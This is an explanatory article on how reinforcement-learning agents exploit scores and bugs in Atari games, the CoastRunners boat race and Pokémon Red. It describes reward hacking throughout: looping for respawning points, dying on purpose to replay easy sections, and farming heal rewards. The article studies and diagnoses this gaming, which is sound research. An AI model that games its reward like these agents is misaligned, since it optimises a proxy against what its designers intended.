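# How Game-Playing Agents Exploit Scores and Bugs in Atari, Boat and Racing Games

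## How a video game is turned into a learning problem

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Video games became a standard way to test reinforcement learning in the 2010s. Most older games already display a score that can serve as the reward, so a researcher can compare two learning methods by having both play Space Invaders and seeing which scores higher.

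Agents trained in this way have often found ways to score without playing the game as intended. Some circle past targets that keep reappearing, some lose a life on purpose to replay an easy stretch, and others trigger bugs or repeat a memorised sequence of button presses. Each of these is an exploit, meaning behaviour that raises the measured score in a way that the designers of the game or the benchmark (the shared test researchers use to compare methods) did not intend. Readers need to know something about how the game and the agent are connected to understand what went wrong in a particular case.

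### The Arcade Learning Environment

Much of the evidence comes from the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned its games into a benchmark, partly because there are over 500 of them and partly because nobody wrote them with a learning method in mind. A cartridge typically holds only 2 to 4 kilobytes of game code, and the console has 128 bytes of working memory. The joystick has nine positions, three on each axis (Farebrother and Castro, 2024, *CALE*), and one button. Each position can be used with or without the button, which makes 18 possible actions, including doing nothing.

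The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is a layer of software around Stella, an emulator, which is a program that imitates the console so that the original games run on a modern computer. One step of play goes like this:

1. The agent receives a frame, a picture 160 pixels wide and 210 high. (Researchers can also choose to give it the 128 bytes of memory.)
2. The agent picks one of the 18 actions, and the ALE passes it to Stella as if someone had moved the joystick.
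3. Stella runs the game's code forward and returns the new picture and the new contents of memory.
4. The ALE works out the score from memory and, in most games, subtracts the previous score. The difference is the agent's reward for that step.
5. The ALE checks whether the game is over. If it is, emulation stops until the researcher's program sends a reset command.

The official *Arcade Learning Environment Technical Manual* (Machado, Hausknecht and Bellemare, 2018) includes a complete program, about a page long, that plays at random. Its core is a loop of a few lines that takes an action, adds the reward to a running total and repeats until the game ends.

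Step 4 requires a good deal of manual work because Atari games don't store the score in a common place. Defazio and Graepel (2014) point out in *A Comparison of Learning Algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* that someone has to find where each game keeps its score in memory and what marks the end of play. Version 0.4 of the Arcade Learning Environment covered 61 games prepared this way. The reward is therefore a number that a small piece of human-written code extracts from memory. It normally matches the score on the screen, but it isn't guaranteed to.

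Similar software exists for later consoles. The Farama Foundation's Stable Retro covers the Sega Genesis, the Super Nintendo and others. According to the foundation's *Game Integration* guide, adding a game requires a starting state, a reward function and a condition for the end of play, the last two usually built from variables at known memory addresses. The condition for running out of lives differs between games because the lives counter then stands at 0 in some and −1 in others.

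### Reward, return and the length of an episode

The reward is the number the agent receives after each step. An episode is one play of the game, from the start to game over or to a time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and most agents compute it with a discount: a reward counts for less the later it arrives. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

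In an exercise from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent receives rewards of 2, 0 and 5 with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. The return is 2 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.25, while the undiscounted sum is 7.

Atari researchers use much milder discounts, though their effect is stronger than it looks. Defazio and Graepel set γ to 0.993 for an agent that acted 12 times a second. At that rate, a point ten seconds away is worth about 43% of a point now, and a point a minute away is worth less than 1%. When they tried other values on five games, factors between 0.5 and 0.9 worked badly, as did factors above 0.9999, and the best value differed from game to game.

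Oddly, researchers then judge the agent on the undiscounted score. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that agents generally score better when they train on the discounted sum, which discourages them from putting off scoring. Still, even without any exploit, the agent optimises a slightly different quantity from the one in the results table.

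The Atari console draws 60 frames a second, and an agent that chooses a new action on every frame plays with what Defazio and Graepel call inhuman jitter. Most researchers therefore use frame skipping, in which the software repeats each action for four or five frames before the agent chooses again.

Many games give the player several lives, and the episode normally runs until the last one is lost. Losing a life does not in itself change the score in most games, so it brings no negative reward; the agent loses only the points it might otherwise have earned. Some researchers instead end training episodes at the first lost life, which teaches the agent that death cuts off all further reward. Machado and colleagues cite earlier work in which this hurt performance, and recommend using only the game-over signal. The Farama Foundation gives the same advice in its *FAQ* for the ALE and asks researchers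 who don't follow it to say so.

Then there is the episode cap, a limit on play time after which the episode ends even if the game has not. The ALE sets none by default. Bellemare and colleagues used five minutes of play, or 18,000 frames, and they explain why the software needs such a function at all: in Tennis an agent can hold up the game forever by refusing to serve. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page lists eight games, Tennis and Breakout among them, that stay frozen until the player presses something. In the 2012 tests a policy of doing nothing came out best in Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, ahead of every learning agent, because a player who never plays never loses a point. (A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action.)

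### Two ways to learn from the same score

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network on the rewards of individual steps. Its best-known Atari agent is DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, whose 2015 version played above human level in 29 of 49 games, by the count in *Learning to Play* (2026). For each possible action the network outputs an estimate, q, of the discounted return that will follow. After a step, the training procedure computes an error:

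$$R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a \tilde{q}(S_{t+1}, a) - q(S_t, A_t)$$

The last term is the old estimate for the action just taken. The first two terms give a better-informed estimate by adding the reward received to the discounted value of the best action available in the new situation, as estimated by a slightly older copy of the network. The procedure adjusts the weights to shrink the difference between the two estimates. Over millions of steps, points scored at one moment raise the estimates for the actions just before them, then for the actions before those, and so on back through the game.

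An evolution strategy learns from the final score of each episode, without working out which action earned which point. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) applied this approach to Atari in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) showed that a much simpler version from the 1970s does about as well. The simpler version starts with one network of 1.7 million weights and makes 798 copies, adding a little random noise to the weights of each. Every copy plays one episode. The program ranks the copies by final score and moves the network's weights towards the average of the best 50, with higher-ranked copies counting for more. It then repeats the process from the new weights.

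The two methods should therefore be open to somewhat different exploits. If an agent gives up a life to score points a minute later, a discounting method gives those points almost no weight, while an evolution strategy counts them in full as long as they come before the episode ends. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let episodes run across several lives so that their agents could learn such strategies. The weakness of evolution strategies is that they can settle early on one way of playing. The team's Seaquest agents dived to the sea floor, shot left and right and ran out of oxygen. This scored far better than random play and was hard to improve on by small changes. The behaviour is strange but hardly an exploit, since an agent that surfaced for air could have scored more.

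In both methods, the score is the only information about the game's purpose that enters the calculation. This matters more for exploits than the differences between the methods. Finishing the level or winning the match affects what the agent learns only to the extent that it brings points or gives access to more of them. Machado and colleagues warned in 2017 that agents can maximise their score by "getting stuck" in a loop of small rewards while ignoring what a human would consider the main goal.

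Such a loop can earn a higher return than finishing the game. At a discount factor of 0.9, one point per step forever gives a return of 10. A finish line that ends the game and awards points only once, after ten steps without any, would have to award nearly 29 to match that. Without discounting, the loop does even better, because its total keeps growing until the episode reaches its length cap.

According to the Farama Foundation's guide to console games, the ideal reward would be a single point for beating the game, because an agent could not earn it any other way. But an agent that starts out pressing buttons at random will practically never beat the game, so it would have no reward to learn from. The score is a substitute that the agent receives often enough to learn from, and every exploit depends on a difference between raising the score and beating the game.

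### Four places where the fault can lie

When an agent games the score, the remedy depends on which of four parts of the setup let it happen, so the diagnosis needs to identify that part.

1. The game's own scoring rule. The game pays out as its programmers intended, but the points do not track progress or victory. The Farama Foundation's guide describes games in which a player can stand in one place and hit the same enemy each time it reappears, for as many points as they like. Human players could do this too. Most would get bored.
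2. A setting the researchers added. The discount factor, the episode cap and the decision to end episodes at a lost life all belong here. So do reward clipping, which cuts every reward to the range from −1 to 1, and shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for intermediate steps meant to make a task easier to learn.
3. A bug in the original game. The cartridge's code does something its programmers did not intend, and would do it for a human with the same timing. Machado and colleagues mention Q*bert as a game where a perfectly timed sequence of actions can do this.
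4. A bug in the emulator or the wrapper, meaning the code that reads score and game over out of memory. The same Farama guide gives a typical case. Someone tells the software that the score takes up four bytes when it takes up two. All goes well until a later level puts the neighbouring memory to some other use, and the agent suddenly receives an enormous reward.

A few checks help to tell them apart. If the reward jumps while the score on the screen does not, the wrapper is the first thing to check. If the same button presses earn the same points on a real console, the emulator is not the cause. It can still be hard to settle, decades later, whether the designers meant the game to award points that way. If the behaviour disappears when the researchers change one of their own settings, that setting was at least part of the cause.

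Some exploits have two causes. In Tennis, the scoring rule does not penalize stalling, and the researchers' cap on episode length turns an endless stall into a finished episode with a respectable score of zero. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) uses the ALE to argue that researchers should be more precise about how a benchmark maps onto the mathematics. Diagnosing exploits is one good reason for this precision, since a paper that omits its rule on lives or its episode cap omits a possible cause.

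### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Many of the best-known exploits come from case reports, in which a team trained an agent, watched it play and described what it did. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report a Q*bert agent that collected close to a million points from a bug whose cause they could not identify. Their report shows that an agent can exploit a bug, but three training runs per game are too few to estimate reliably how often this happens, and watching the screen may not reveal why.

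Controlled experiments can identify causes because they change one thing and hold the rest fixed. Machado and colleagues tested three learning methods on five games, both with and without sticky actions. With sticky actions, there is a fixed probability that the game repeats the previous action instead of using the one just chosen. A large drop in one method's score can therefore be attributed to sticky actions, at least for those games and that probability.

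An audit of published scores examines the conditions under which other people's results were produced. For example, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* includes a review that found papers differing in when an episode ended, how they counted training data and how they summarised performance, even though researchers compared their scores directly. An audit can show that two scores do not measure the same thing, but usually not what either agent was doing on the screen.

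Engineering reports, such as the Farama Foundation's guide with its list of common errors, record what people learned by building these systems. They tend to specify which code went wrong and how to fix it, which academic papers often don't. They seldom include counts or comparisons, so a warning about a respawning enemy is decent evidence that the problem occurs in practice but poor evidence of how many games have it.

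## Point farming outside Atari: the CoastRunners boat and console games

Point farming means repeating one stretch of play for points instead of progressing or winning, such as hitting the same enemy every time it reappears. The most famous case involves a boat, and almost everything known about it comes from a short OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

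### The boat in the lagoon

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had recently begun running experiments in Universe, its software for training and measuring agents. Its researchers included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of learning systems on racing games because they assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race.

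That was a reasonable guess, since a boat that follows the route will hit targets on the way. But the agent found an isolated lagoon with enough room to turn in a large circle and three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It circled there, timing its turns to hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. According to OpenAI, it still scored more than a boat can by completing the course normally, and on average 20 percent more than human players. Its score alone would have made it look better at racing than humans.

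OpenAI did not name the learning algorithm, give the number of training runs or publish the code and raw scores, so it is unclear whether every run ended up in the lagoon or only the one in the video. The 20 percent figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what the human players were trying to do, because people racing to win would have passed up points.

As of 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of the CoastRunners experiment. *Incident 65*, its entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists only OpenAI's own post. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the story from the same post in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour. They wrongly describe CoastRunners as an Atari game from the Arcade Learning Environment. OpenAI ran it in Universe, software it later abandoned. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) explains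 that Universe could run games only in real time and often misread the state of the game, because it worked from the picture on the screen. Repeating the experiment would require rebuilding much of the set-up.

The closest thing to a replication of the boat race is a simplified version in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which uses a ring of eight cells around a wall. Four of the cells carry arrows that point clockwise. Entering an arrow cell in the direction of the arrow earns 3 points, and every move loses 1 point. A full lap therefore earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points in eight moves, while stepping off an arrow and back onto it earns 3 − 2 = 1 point in two moves. Both average half a point per move, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer racing. The researchers also measured net clockwise movement, which was hidden from the agent and is zero for stepping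 back and forth.

*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses the same track and reports that an agent trained only on the visible reward discovers the back-and-forth trick by itself. This is perhaps unsurprising, since an agent moving at random will find a two-move trick long before it completes a lap. The result supports OpenAI's explanation of how a boat can end up farming points. But Leike and colleagues built the loophole into the gridworld on purpose, so we can't use it to estimate how often an agent would find the lagoon in the real game.

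### When circling beats finishing

OpenAI did not publish the point values in CoastRunners, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a boat has reached the mouth of the lagoon and each target is worth 100 points. It has two options:

- Race on. The boat hits a target every 5 seconds and finishes after 40 seconds, having hit eight. The race is then over and there are no more points.
- Circle. Each lap of the lagoon takes 20 seconds and brings 300 points at the end of the lap. The boat can do this forever.

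Racing earns 20 points a second while it lasts, and circling earns only 15. With a discount factor of γ per second, the two returns are

$$G_{\text{race}} = 100\,(\gamma^{5} + \gamma^{10} + \dots + \gamma^{40}), \qquad G_{\text{circle}} = 300\,(\gamma^{20} + \gamma^{40} + \gamma^{60} + \dots) = \frac{300\,\gamma^{20}}{1-\gamma^{20}}$$

| Discount factor per second | Race on | Circle |
|---|---|---|
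| 0.95 | 298 | 168 |
| 0.99 | 642 | 1,348 |
| 1 (no discounting), play stops after ten minutes | 800 | 9,000 |

The best policy in this imaginary race changes at a discount factor of about 0.976. Below that, the next few targets make up most of the discounted score, and racing reaches them faster. Above it, later points count enough that collecting them slowly forever is better than collecting them quickly until the race ends. The discount factor Defazio and Graepel used for Atari is equivalent to about 0.92 per second, so an agent using it would finish the race.

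With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus for finishing would have to be about 1,050 points to make finishing the better choice, which is more than all eight targets are worth together. Without discounting, and with a ten-minute limit, the bonus would have to be more than 8,200 points.

In the actual game, the lagoon may have given more points per second than the open course, in which case even a short-sighted agent would have stayed there. OpenAI reported neither the discount factor nor the rule that ended an episode, so outsiders can't work out how much the researchers' settings contributed to the agent's behavior.

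### Rewards that cannot pay for a loop

Researchers had run into this kind of circling long before CoastRunners. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle towards a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. This was a shaping reward, and it raises the question of which such rewards a researcher can add without changing the best policy.

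Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the standard answer. The researcher first assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s of the game. For a race, it could be the distance covered along the course. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the shaping reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This works a bit like height on a hill. The agent gains reward as it climbs and loses the same amount on the way down, so walking in a circle adds nothing to its total.

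To see why, add up the discounted shaping rewards over n steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{t}F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^{2}\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = \gamma^{n}\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes and only the first and last terms remain. If the agent loops back to its starting state, the total for the lap is (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s₀). This is zero without discounting, and slightly negative with discounting and a positive potential.

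When the potential is negative, each lap yields a small gain, but this doesn't make looping any more attractive than the alternatives. As play continues, γⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total shaping reward approaches −Φ(s₀) for every policy that starts in the same state. (If the game ends, the same holds as long as the final state has potential zero.) Since every policy receives the same total, their ranking doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy rank first, unless one assumes more about the task.

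Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a numerical example. A bicycle moves along a row of four positions towards a goal worth 100 points and loses 1 point with each step. If it gets 3 extra points for every step towards the goal, one step forward and one step back earn (−1 + 3) + (−1) = 1 point, and the bicycle can repeat this forever. If the positions instead get potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the step back loses 3 points on top of the usual 1. The round trip then loses 2 points, as it did without a shaping reward.

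The targets in the lagoon fail this test. After a lap, the boat is back where it started and all three targets have reappeared, but the score has gone up, which no potential function can produce.

### Whether the researchers or the game made the mistake

The theorem has led to a second account of what went wrong. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind blog post, uses CoastRunners to illustrate badly designed reward shaping. It says the goal was to finish the race quickly and the agent "was given a shaping reward" for hitting the blocks along the track. On this account, the fault lay in a reward that the researchers added, and the obvious repair would be to remove it or make it potential-based.

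In OpenAI's account, by contrast, the points came from the game's own score, which the researchers wrongly assumed reflected finishing the race. This version deserves more trust because it comes from the people who ran the experiment, and the DeepMind post cites it as its source. If so, the fault lay in the game's scoring rule and in the decision to use it as a measure of racing. OpenAI's account doesn't suggest a bug in the game or in Universe.

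The two accounts also lead to different fixes. Ng and colleagues' theorem applies when a shaping reward is added to a reward that already describes the task. If OpenAI's agent received only the game's score, it had no such reward, and removing the target points would have left it with nothing to learn from. Replacing them with a potential-based reward for progress wouldn't have been enough, because under the theorem's conditions every policy would then earn the same total, including sitting still. Someone would have had to add a reward for finishing. In the invented race above, 1,000 points for crossing the line would be worth 669 at the mouth of the lagoon with a discount factor of 0.99. If all the other rewards came from potentials, the boat would gain nothing by circling instead. OpenAI suggested other remedies, such as learning from human demonstrations and feedback, which researchers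 have since tested on other games.

Dharna and colleagues place more emphasis on the layout of the course. They think the agent would probably not have learned to circle forever if the targets had been in slightly different places or the track had no lagoon. That seems plausible, though nobody has tested it. If they are right, reading the scoring rule alone would not have revealed the problem. Someone would also have had to notice that three targets were close enough together, and reappeared quickly enough, to be worth circling.

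Krakovna and colleagues point out that if a benchmark is meant to compare learning algorithms, finding a loophole is a good sign, because the algorithm has done what it was supposed to do with the reward it got. I would add the condition that the table describe the number as a score. OpenAI, however, wanted its benchmark to measure performance on racing games, and a boat that never finishes is a problem for that purpose.

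### Scoring loops in console games

OpenAI soon saw the same behaviour in console games. Gym Retro, which replaced OpenAI's Universe and preceded Stable Retro, made more than 1,000 of these games available to learning agents. OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018) mentions "numerous examples" of games in which the agent farmed points instead of completing the mission. Two video clips show characters in Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance stuck in endless loops because the loops earn points quickly.

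In the announcement, as in the CoastRunners post, OpenAI did not say how many games had the problem, what the loops consisted of or how the scores compared with normal play. Still, the announcement makes it unlikely that the CoastRunners result was due only to one badly laid-out course. The problem again came from using the game's score as a stand-in for the mission.

### Farming without a score: Pokémon Red

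Pokémon Red, a Game Boy role-playing game from 1996, has no running score to farm. The player explores a map, catches creatures, trains them in battles and defeats a series of gym leaders. Researchers have to write the whole reward themselves, so when an agent farms it, the fault is in a setting they added.

Peter Whidden, whose 2023 video of an agent playing Pokémon Red drew millions of views, described an early attempt to Dharna and colleagues. His program stored shrunken copies of the screens the agent had seen and gave a reward whenever a new screen was different enough from all of them. This got the agent out of the starting room quickly, but once outdoors it stopped at a spot in the first town with animated water, flowers and people walking about. The animation kept producing "new" screens, so the agent could earn rewards more easily by staying there than by walking to the next town.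 Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, a team that includes Whidden, found a more elaborate case. Their agent received 2 points for each completed event, such as an important battle or a step in the story, and smaller amounts for visiting new places and gaining levels. It also received a reward when its Pokémon regained health:

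$$R_{\text{heal}} = 2.5\,\sum_{i} \frac{h'_i - h_i}{H_i}$$

Here hᵢ and h′ᵢ are the health of the i-th Pokémon before and after the step, Hᵢ is its full health, and the sum runs over the party of up to six. The formula resembles a potential-based reward with health as the potential, except that it rewards gains in health without penalizing losses. Each injury therefore gives the agent a chance to collect more reward by healing. A Pokémon that recovers half its health twice yields 2.5 points, more than a completed event.

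Agents that started with the Pokémon Bulbasaur learned to exploit this in a cave called Mt. Moon. They picked fights with wild Zubats, which drain health from their opponent, and used Bulbasaur's Leech Seed to drain it back, so the fights went on almost endlessly. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent went to a Pokémon Center, where healing is free, and collected another reward.

Pleines and colleagues also trained agents without the heal reward, with five training runs for each version. The averages per episode show what changed:

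| Starting Pokémon | Heal reward | Heals | Pokémon Center visits | Episodes reaching Cerulean City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulbasaur | yes | 399 | 88 | 0% |
| Bulbasaur | no | 9 | about 0 | 26% |
| Squirtle | yes | 13 | 19 | 85% |
| Squirtle | no | 1 | about 0 | 91% |

This is much better evidence about the cause than anything on CoastRunners, because the farming stopped when the researchers removed one reward. It also shows that the same reward can be harmless or ruinous depending on the starting Pokémon. In three other versions of the experiment, at least one run in five farmed differently, by fighting wild Pokémon near the starting town and going home to the player's mother to heal.

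Without the reward, however, agents stopped visiting Pokémon Centers, so they restarted from the first town when the whole party fainted. Among the Squirtle agents, the share that beat the second gym leader fell from 27 to 7 percent, although results varied a lot between runs.

Discounting probably made the farming more attractive. With the team's discount factor of 0.997 per step, a 2-point reward for an event 3,000 steps away is worth about 0.0002 points now, and beating the first gym leader took more than 3,000 steps on average. Recovering a tenth of one Pokémon's health earns 0.25 points immediately.

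*PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) describes a simpler loop, in which the first agents paced between two tiles to collect small rewards for movement. The researchers added penalties for returning to the same tile too often and for repeating patterns of button presses. In samples of 1,000 episodes, the share with loops fell from 41.2 to 4.7 percent. But they counted an episode as a loop if the agent visited one tile more than ten times or set off the pattern detector more than 20 times, which is close to what the penalties punish. The drop therefore shows that the agent learned to avoid the penalties, but it is weaker evidence that the agent played better. The researchers chose mild penalties because large ones had made training collapse. They also added a small bonus for breaking out of a repetitive pattern. An agent could in principle farm this bonus by starting patterns in order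 to break them, though the researchers don't report that any agent did.

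## Atari agents that repeat sections or give up lives for points

Two years before OpenAI wrote about its boat, researchers had seen Atari agents loop for points. In *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*, Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues (2014) trained agents on 61 games by neuroevolution, a family of methods that evolve neural networks. Each generation had 100 networks, and each network played one episode. The best scorers became the parents of the next generation, which inherited a mixture of their weights with some random changes. Training ran for 250 generations according to the University of Texas at Austin's website, which has videos of the best agents, or 150 according to a January 2014 version of the paper.

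Episodes ended at game over or after 50,000 frames, just under 14 minutes of play. Selection depended only on the final score, as in an evolution strategy. In Gopher, Elevator Action and Krull, the team found agents that could have gone on scoring forever if the frame limit had not ended the episode.

### Endless scoring in Gopher, Elevator Action and Krull

In Gopher, the player defends carrots from a gopher. The agent kept the gopher away from the last carrot by reacting quickly and hitting it hard with a shovel, which Hausknecht and colleagues thought a human would struggle to keep up for long. This doesn't seem to be an exploit, because protecting the carrots is the goal of the game and the agent did it without slipping up.

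The Elevator Action agent repeated a sequence of timed jumps and ducks that let it dodge bullets and defeat enemies. In the video, bullets sometimes touch the player and the death animation starts, but the player doesn't die. The University of Texas at Austin page suggests that this might be a bug in the game. The emulator could also be the cause, since the researchers don't report trying the same moves on a real console. It is unclear how much the sequence depends on this glitch, because the agent dodged many of the bullets anyway.

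In Krull, the agent repeats a loop that spans several screens. It gains an extra life by surviving a stage called the Widow of the Web, loses that life while riding a Fire Mare across the Iron Desert, and eventually returns to the web. Each round adds points and leaves the number of lives unchanged, so the game never has to end. Hausknecht and colleagues thought this was probably a design flaw, because most Atari games give extra lives only at score thresholds that are increasingly far apart.

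To see why such thresholds are safer, suppose a player starts with three lives, and each round of a loop earns 5,000 points and then costs one life. If the game gives extra lives at 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 points, the player runs out of lives after six rounds, with 30,000 points. If every round earns an extra life, as in Krull, the player never runs out.

Point farming can be difficult. An agent needs a long sequence of correct moves to complete even one round of the Krull loop. Hausknecht and colleagues compared their evolved agents with two planning programs, which try out future moves in the emulator before choosing one. The simpler planner could look only about a third of a second ahead. The evolved agents outscored both planners in Krull, and the team attributes this to the loop being longer than the planners could foresee.

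Other agents in the study farmed points without an endless loop. In Kung-Fu Master, one stood still and hit the enemies that came to it instead of exploring the map. It scored 99,800 points, while the best human score the team could find was 65,130. The researchers weren't surprised, because their method optimised only the final score.

### Dying on purpose in Road Runner

In Road Runner, Wile E. Coyote chases the player along a desert road. According to the Farama Foundation's *Road Runner* page, the player scores by eating seeds and steel shot and by destroying the coyote. The player starts with three lives and can lose one to the coyote, a truck, a land mine, a cliff or a falling rock.

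Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, describe agents that learn to get themselves killed at a precise moment on Level 1. The death sends the agent back to replay part of the level, where it earns more points than it would on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. In their own videos, they also saw a version of this in which the agent ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote.

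Saunders and colleagues present the Road Runner trick as already known, citing *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016). In a rough classification of games in its appendix, that paper lists Road Runner as having a "score exploit", which it defines as maximising the score without achieving the game's stated objective. The list doesn't mention dying. The 2016 paper therefore supports the claim that Road Runner has an exploit, but the description of how it works comes from Saunders and colleagues. They don't report how many agents learned it or how many points it brought.

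The condition for dying to pay is fairly simple. Suppose an agent reaches the end of Level 1 with n lives, and a player who dies on Level 2 restarts there. Let p₁ be the points from replaying part of Level 1, and p₂ the points the agent collects with each life once it goes on to Level 2. If it goes on at once, it can expect np₂ more points. If it first sacrifices every life but the last, it can expect (n − 1)p₁ + p₂. With at least two lives left, the sacrifice pays when

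$$(n-1)\,p_1 + p_2 > n\,p_2, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p_1 > p_2$$

Here are some invented numbers for an agent with three lives that can earn 2,000 points from each replay:

| Agent | Points per life from Level 2 on | Total if it goes on at once | Total if it dies twice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 500 | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| Skilled | 6,000 | 18,000 | 10,000 |

Dying is the right choice only while the agent is still bad at Level 2. An agent gets better at Level 2 by playing it, but one that keeps dying on Level 1 gets little practice. Saunders and colleagues therefore call the behaviour a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the policy make it worse, although a very different policy would score more. They add that a human player would never get stuck there.

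Discounting may have strengthened the agent's incentive to replay Level 1. The Road Runner agent in their experiments had a discount factor of 0.99 per step, which reduces a reward 400 steps away to less than 2 percent of its value. If Level 2 gives points more slowly than the replayed stretch of Level 1, such an agent could prefer to die even if it could survive on Level 2.

Saunders and colleagues had a person, and later a program trained to imitate that person, block the actions that led to death on Level 1. These deaths became much rarer but still occurred.

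### The respawning bonus in Bank Heist

Five years after the neuroevolution study, *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) reported loops in deep reinforcement learning agents too. These agents were descendants of DQN that trained for 200 million frames per game. In some games, an agent quickly found a loop that gave small but steady rewards and kept repeating it throughout training.

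The example the researchers describe is in Bank Heist, where bonuses reappear when the player changes level. The agent learned to take a bonus, change level, and take the same bonus again until time ran out. The game's own rules restored the bonuses, much as the targets in the CoastRunners lagoon reappeared. The researchers had added a time limit on play without reward to end stuck games, but it could not stop an agent that kept collecting rewards.

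Toromanoff and colleagues saw "very similar" behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham, but they don't describe those loops, so we can't tell whether the Krull agent found the cycle of gaining and losing a life that Hausknecht and colleagues had seen. Toromanoff and colleagues also don't report how many runs ended up in a loop, and for most games they could do only one run per agent.

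### Best policy or failed exploration

An agent may stay in a loop because the scoring rule makes the loop the best policy available, in which case a better learning algorithm would farm points too. It may also stay because it explores too little to find a better policy, and then a better algorithm would abandon the loop.

The two papers that list the most cases disagree about whether these loops are optimal. Bellemare and colleagues' 2016 list includes Kangaroo, Krull, Tutankham and Road Runner. They class these games as easy to explore because an agent can find the exploit by mostly taking the action it estimates to be best, with an occasional random one. They call the resulting behaviour optimal by the benchmark's measure, though uninteresting to humans. Toromanoff and colleagues describe the loops in Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham as suboptimal. They use Kangaroo as their example of poor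 exploration because the agent collects easy rewards on the first level and never tries to reach the next. They suspect that reward clipping makes this worse. Neither paper shows whether a better policy exists for these games.

One way to test the second explanation is to give an agent a reason to explore and see whether it does better. Bellemare and colleagues did this for a different purpose. They trained an agent called A3C with and without a bonus for seeing unfamiliar screens. These are its average scores after 200 million frames, in the version of the benchmark that adds some randomness:

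| Game | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 47 | 5,476 |
| Road Runner | 36,934 | 49,030 |
| Krull | 7,263 | 7,588 |
| Bank Heist | 1,072 | 992 |
| Tutankham | 250 | 133 |

The improvement in Kangaroo is weaker evidence of failed exploration than it seems. A DQN agent without any bonus scored 4,170 there, so A3C's 47 points suggest an agent that had found hardly any rewards, rather than one that kept collecting them on the first level. The bonus made little difference in Krull and Bank Heist, and it hurt performance in Tutankham. This could mean that the agents had nothing better to find, or that a bonus for new screens was not enough to help them find it. The researchers don't say which of these agents were looping.

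Later scores favour the second reading for Bank Heist. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that the MEME agent averaged 87,793 points after a billion frames of training. The earlier Agent57 reached only 364 after the same amount of play and 17,274 after 90 billion frames. All the agents played under the same scoring rule, so scores of around a thousand points were far below the limit. In Road Runner, MEME averaged 447,833 after 200 million frames, about 12 times the A3C score without a bonus. This fits Saunders and colleagues' view that dying on Level 1 is a local optimum.

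We can't tell from the score alone whether MEME played Bank Heist properly or found a faster loop. The spread of its scores in that game, ±104,612, was larger than their average. Different time limits could also explain part of the gap between papers.

Krull fits the first explanation best, at least for the loop that Hausknecht and colleagues described. Without a time limit, an agent that can score points forever will eventually outscore any strategy that ends the game. Only another endless loop that earns points faster could do better.

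Repeating a section for points can be a poor policy in one experiment and an excellent one in another, depending on the time limit the researchers set. Suppose a loop earns 10 points every 100 frames, while normal play earns 20,000 points before the game ends. Under the 50,000-frame cap from 2014, the loop would earn only 5,000 points. Toromanoff and colleagues allowed up to 100 hours, or 21.6 million frames, in which the same loop would earn over two million.

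The evidence for the remaining games is weaker. The Gopher agent's policy may well be optimal, but the agent also does what the game's designers wanted. The loop found in Elevator Action in 2014 was also endless, but perhaps only because of a bug. Toromanoff and colleagues found no registered human world record for that game, so there is no good human score to compare it with. Kangaroo looks more like failed exploration, mainly because they saw that their agent never tried the next level. Tutankham could be either an exploit or failed exploration.

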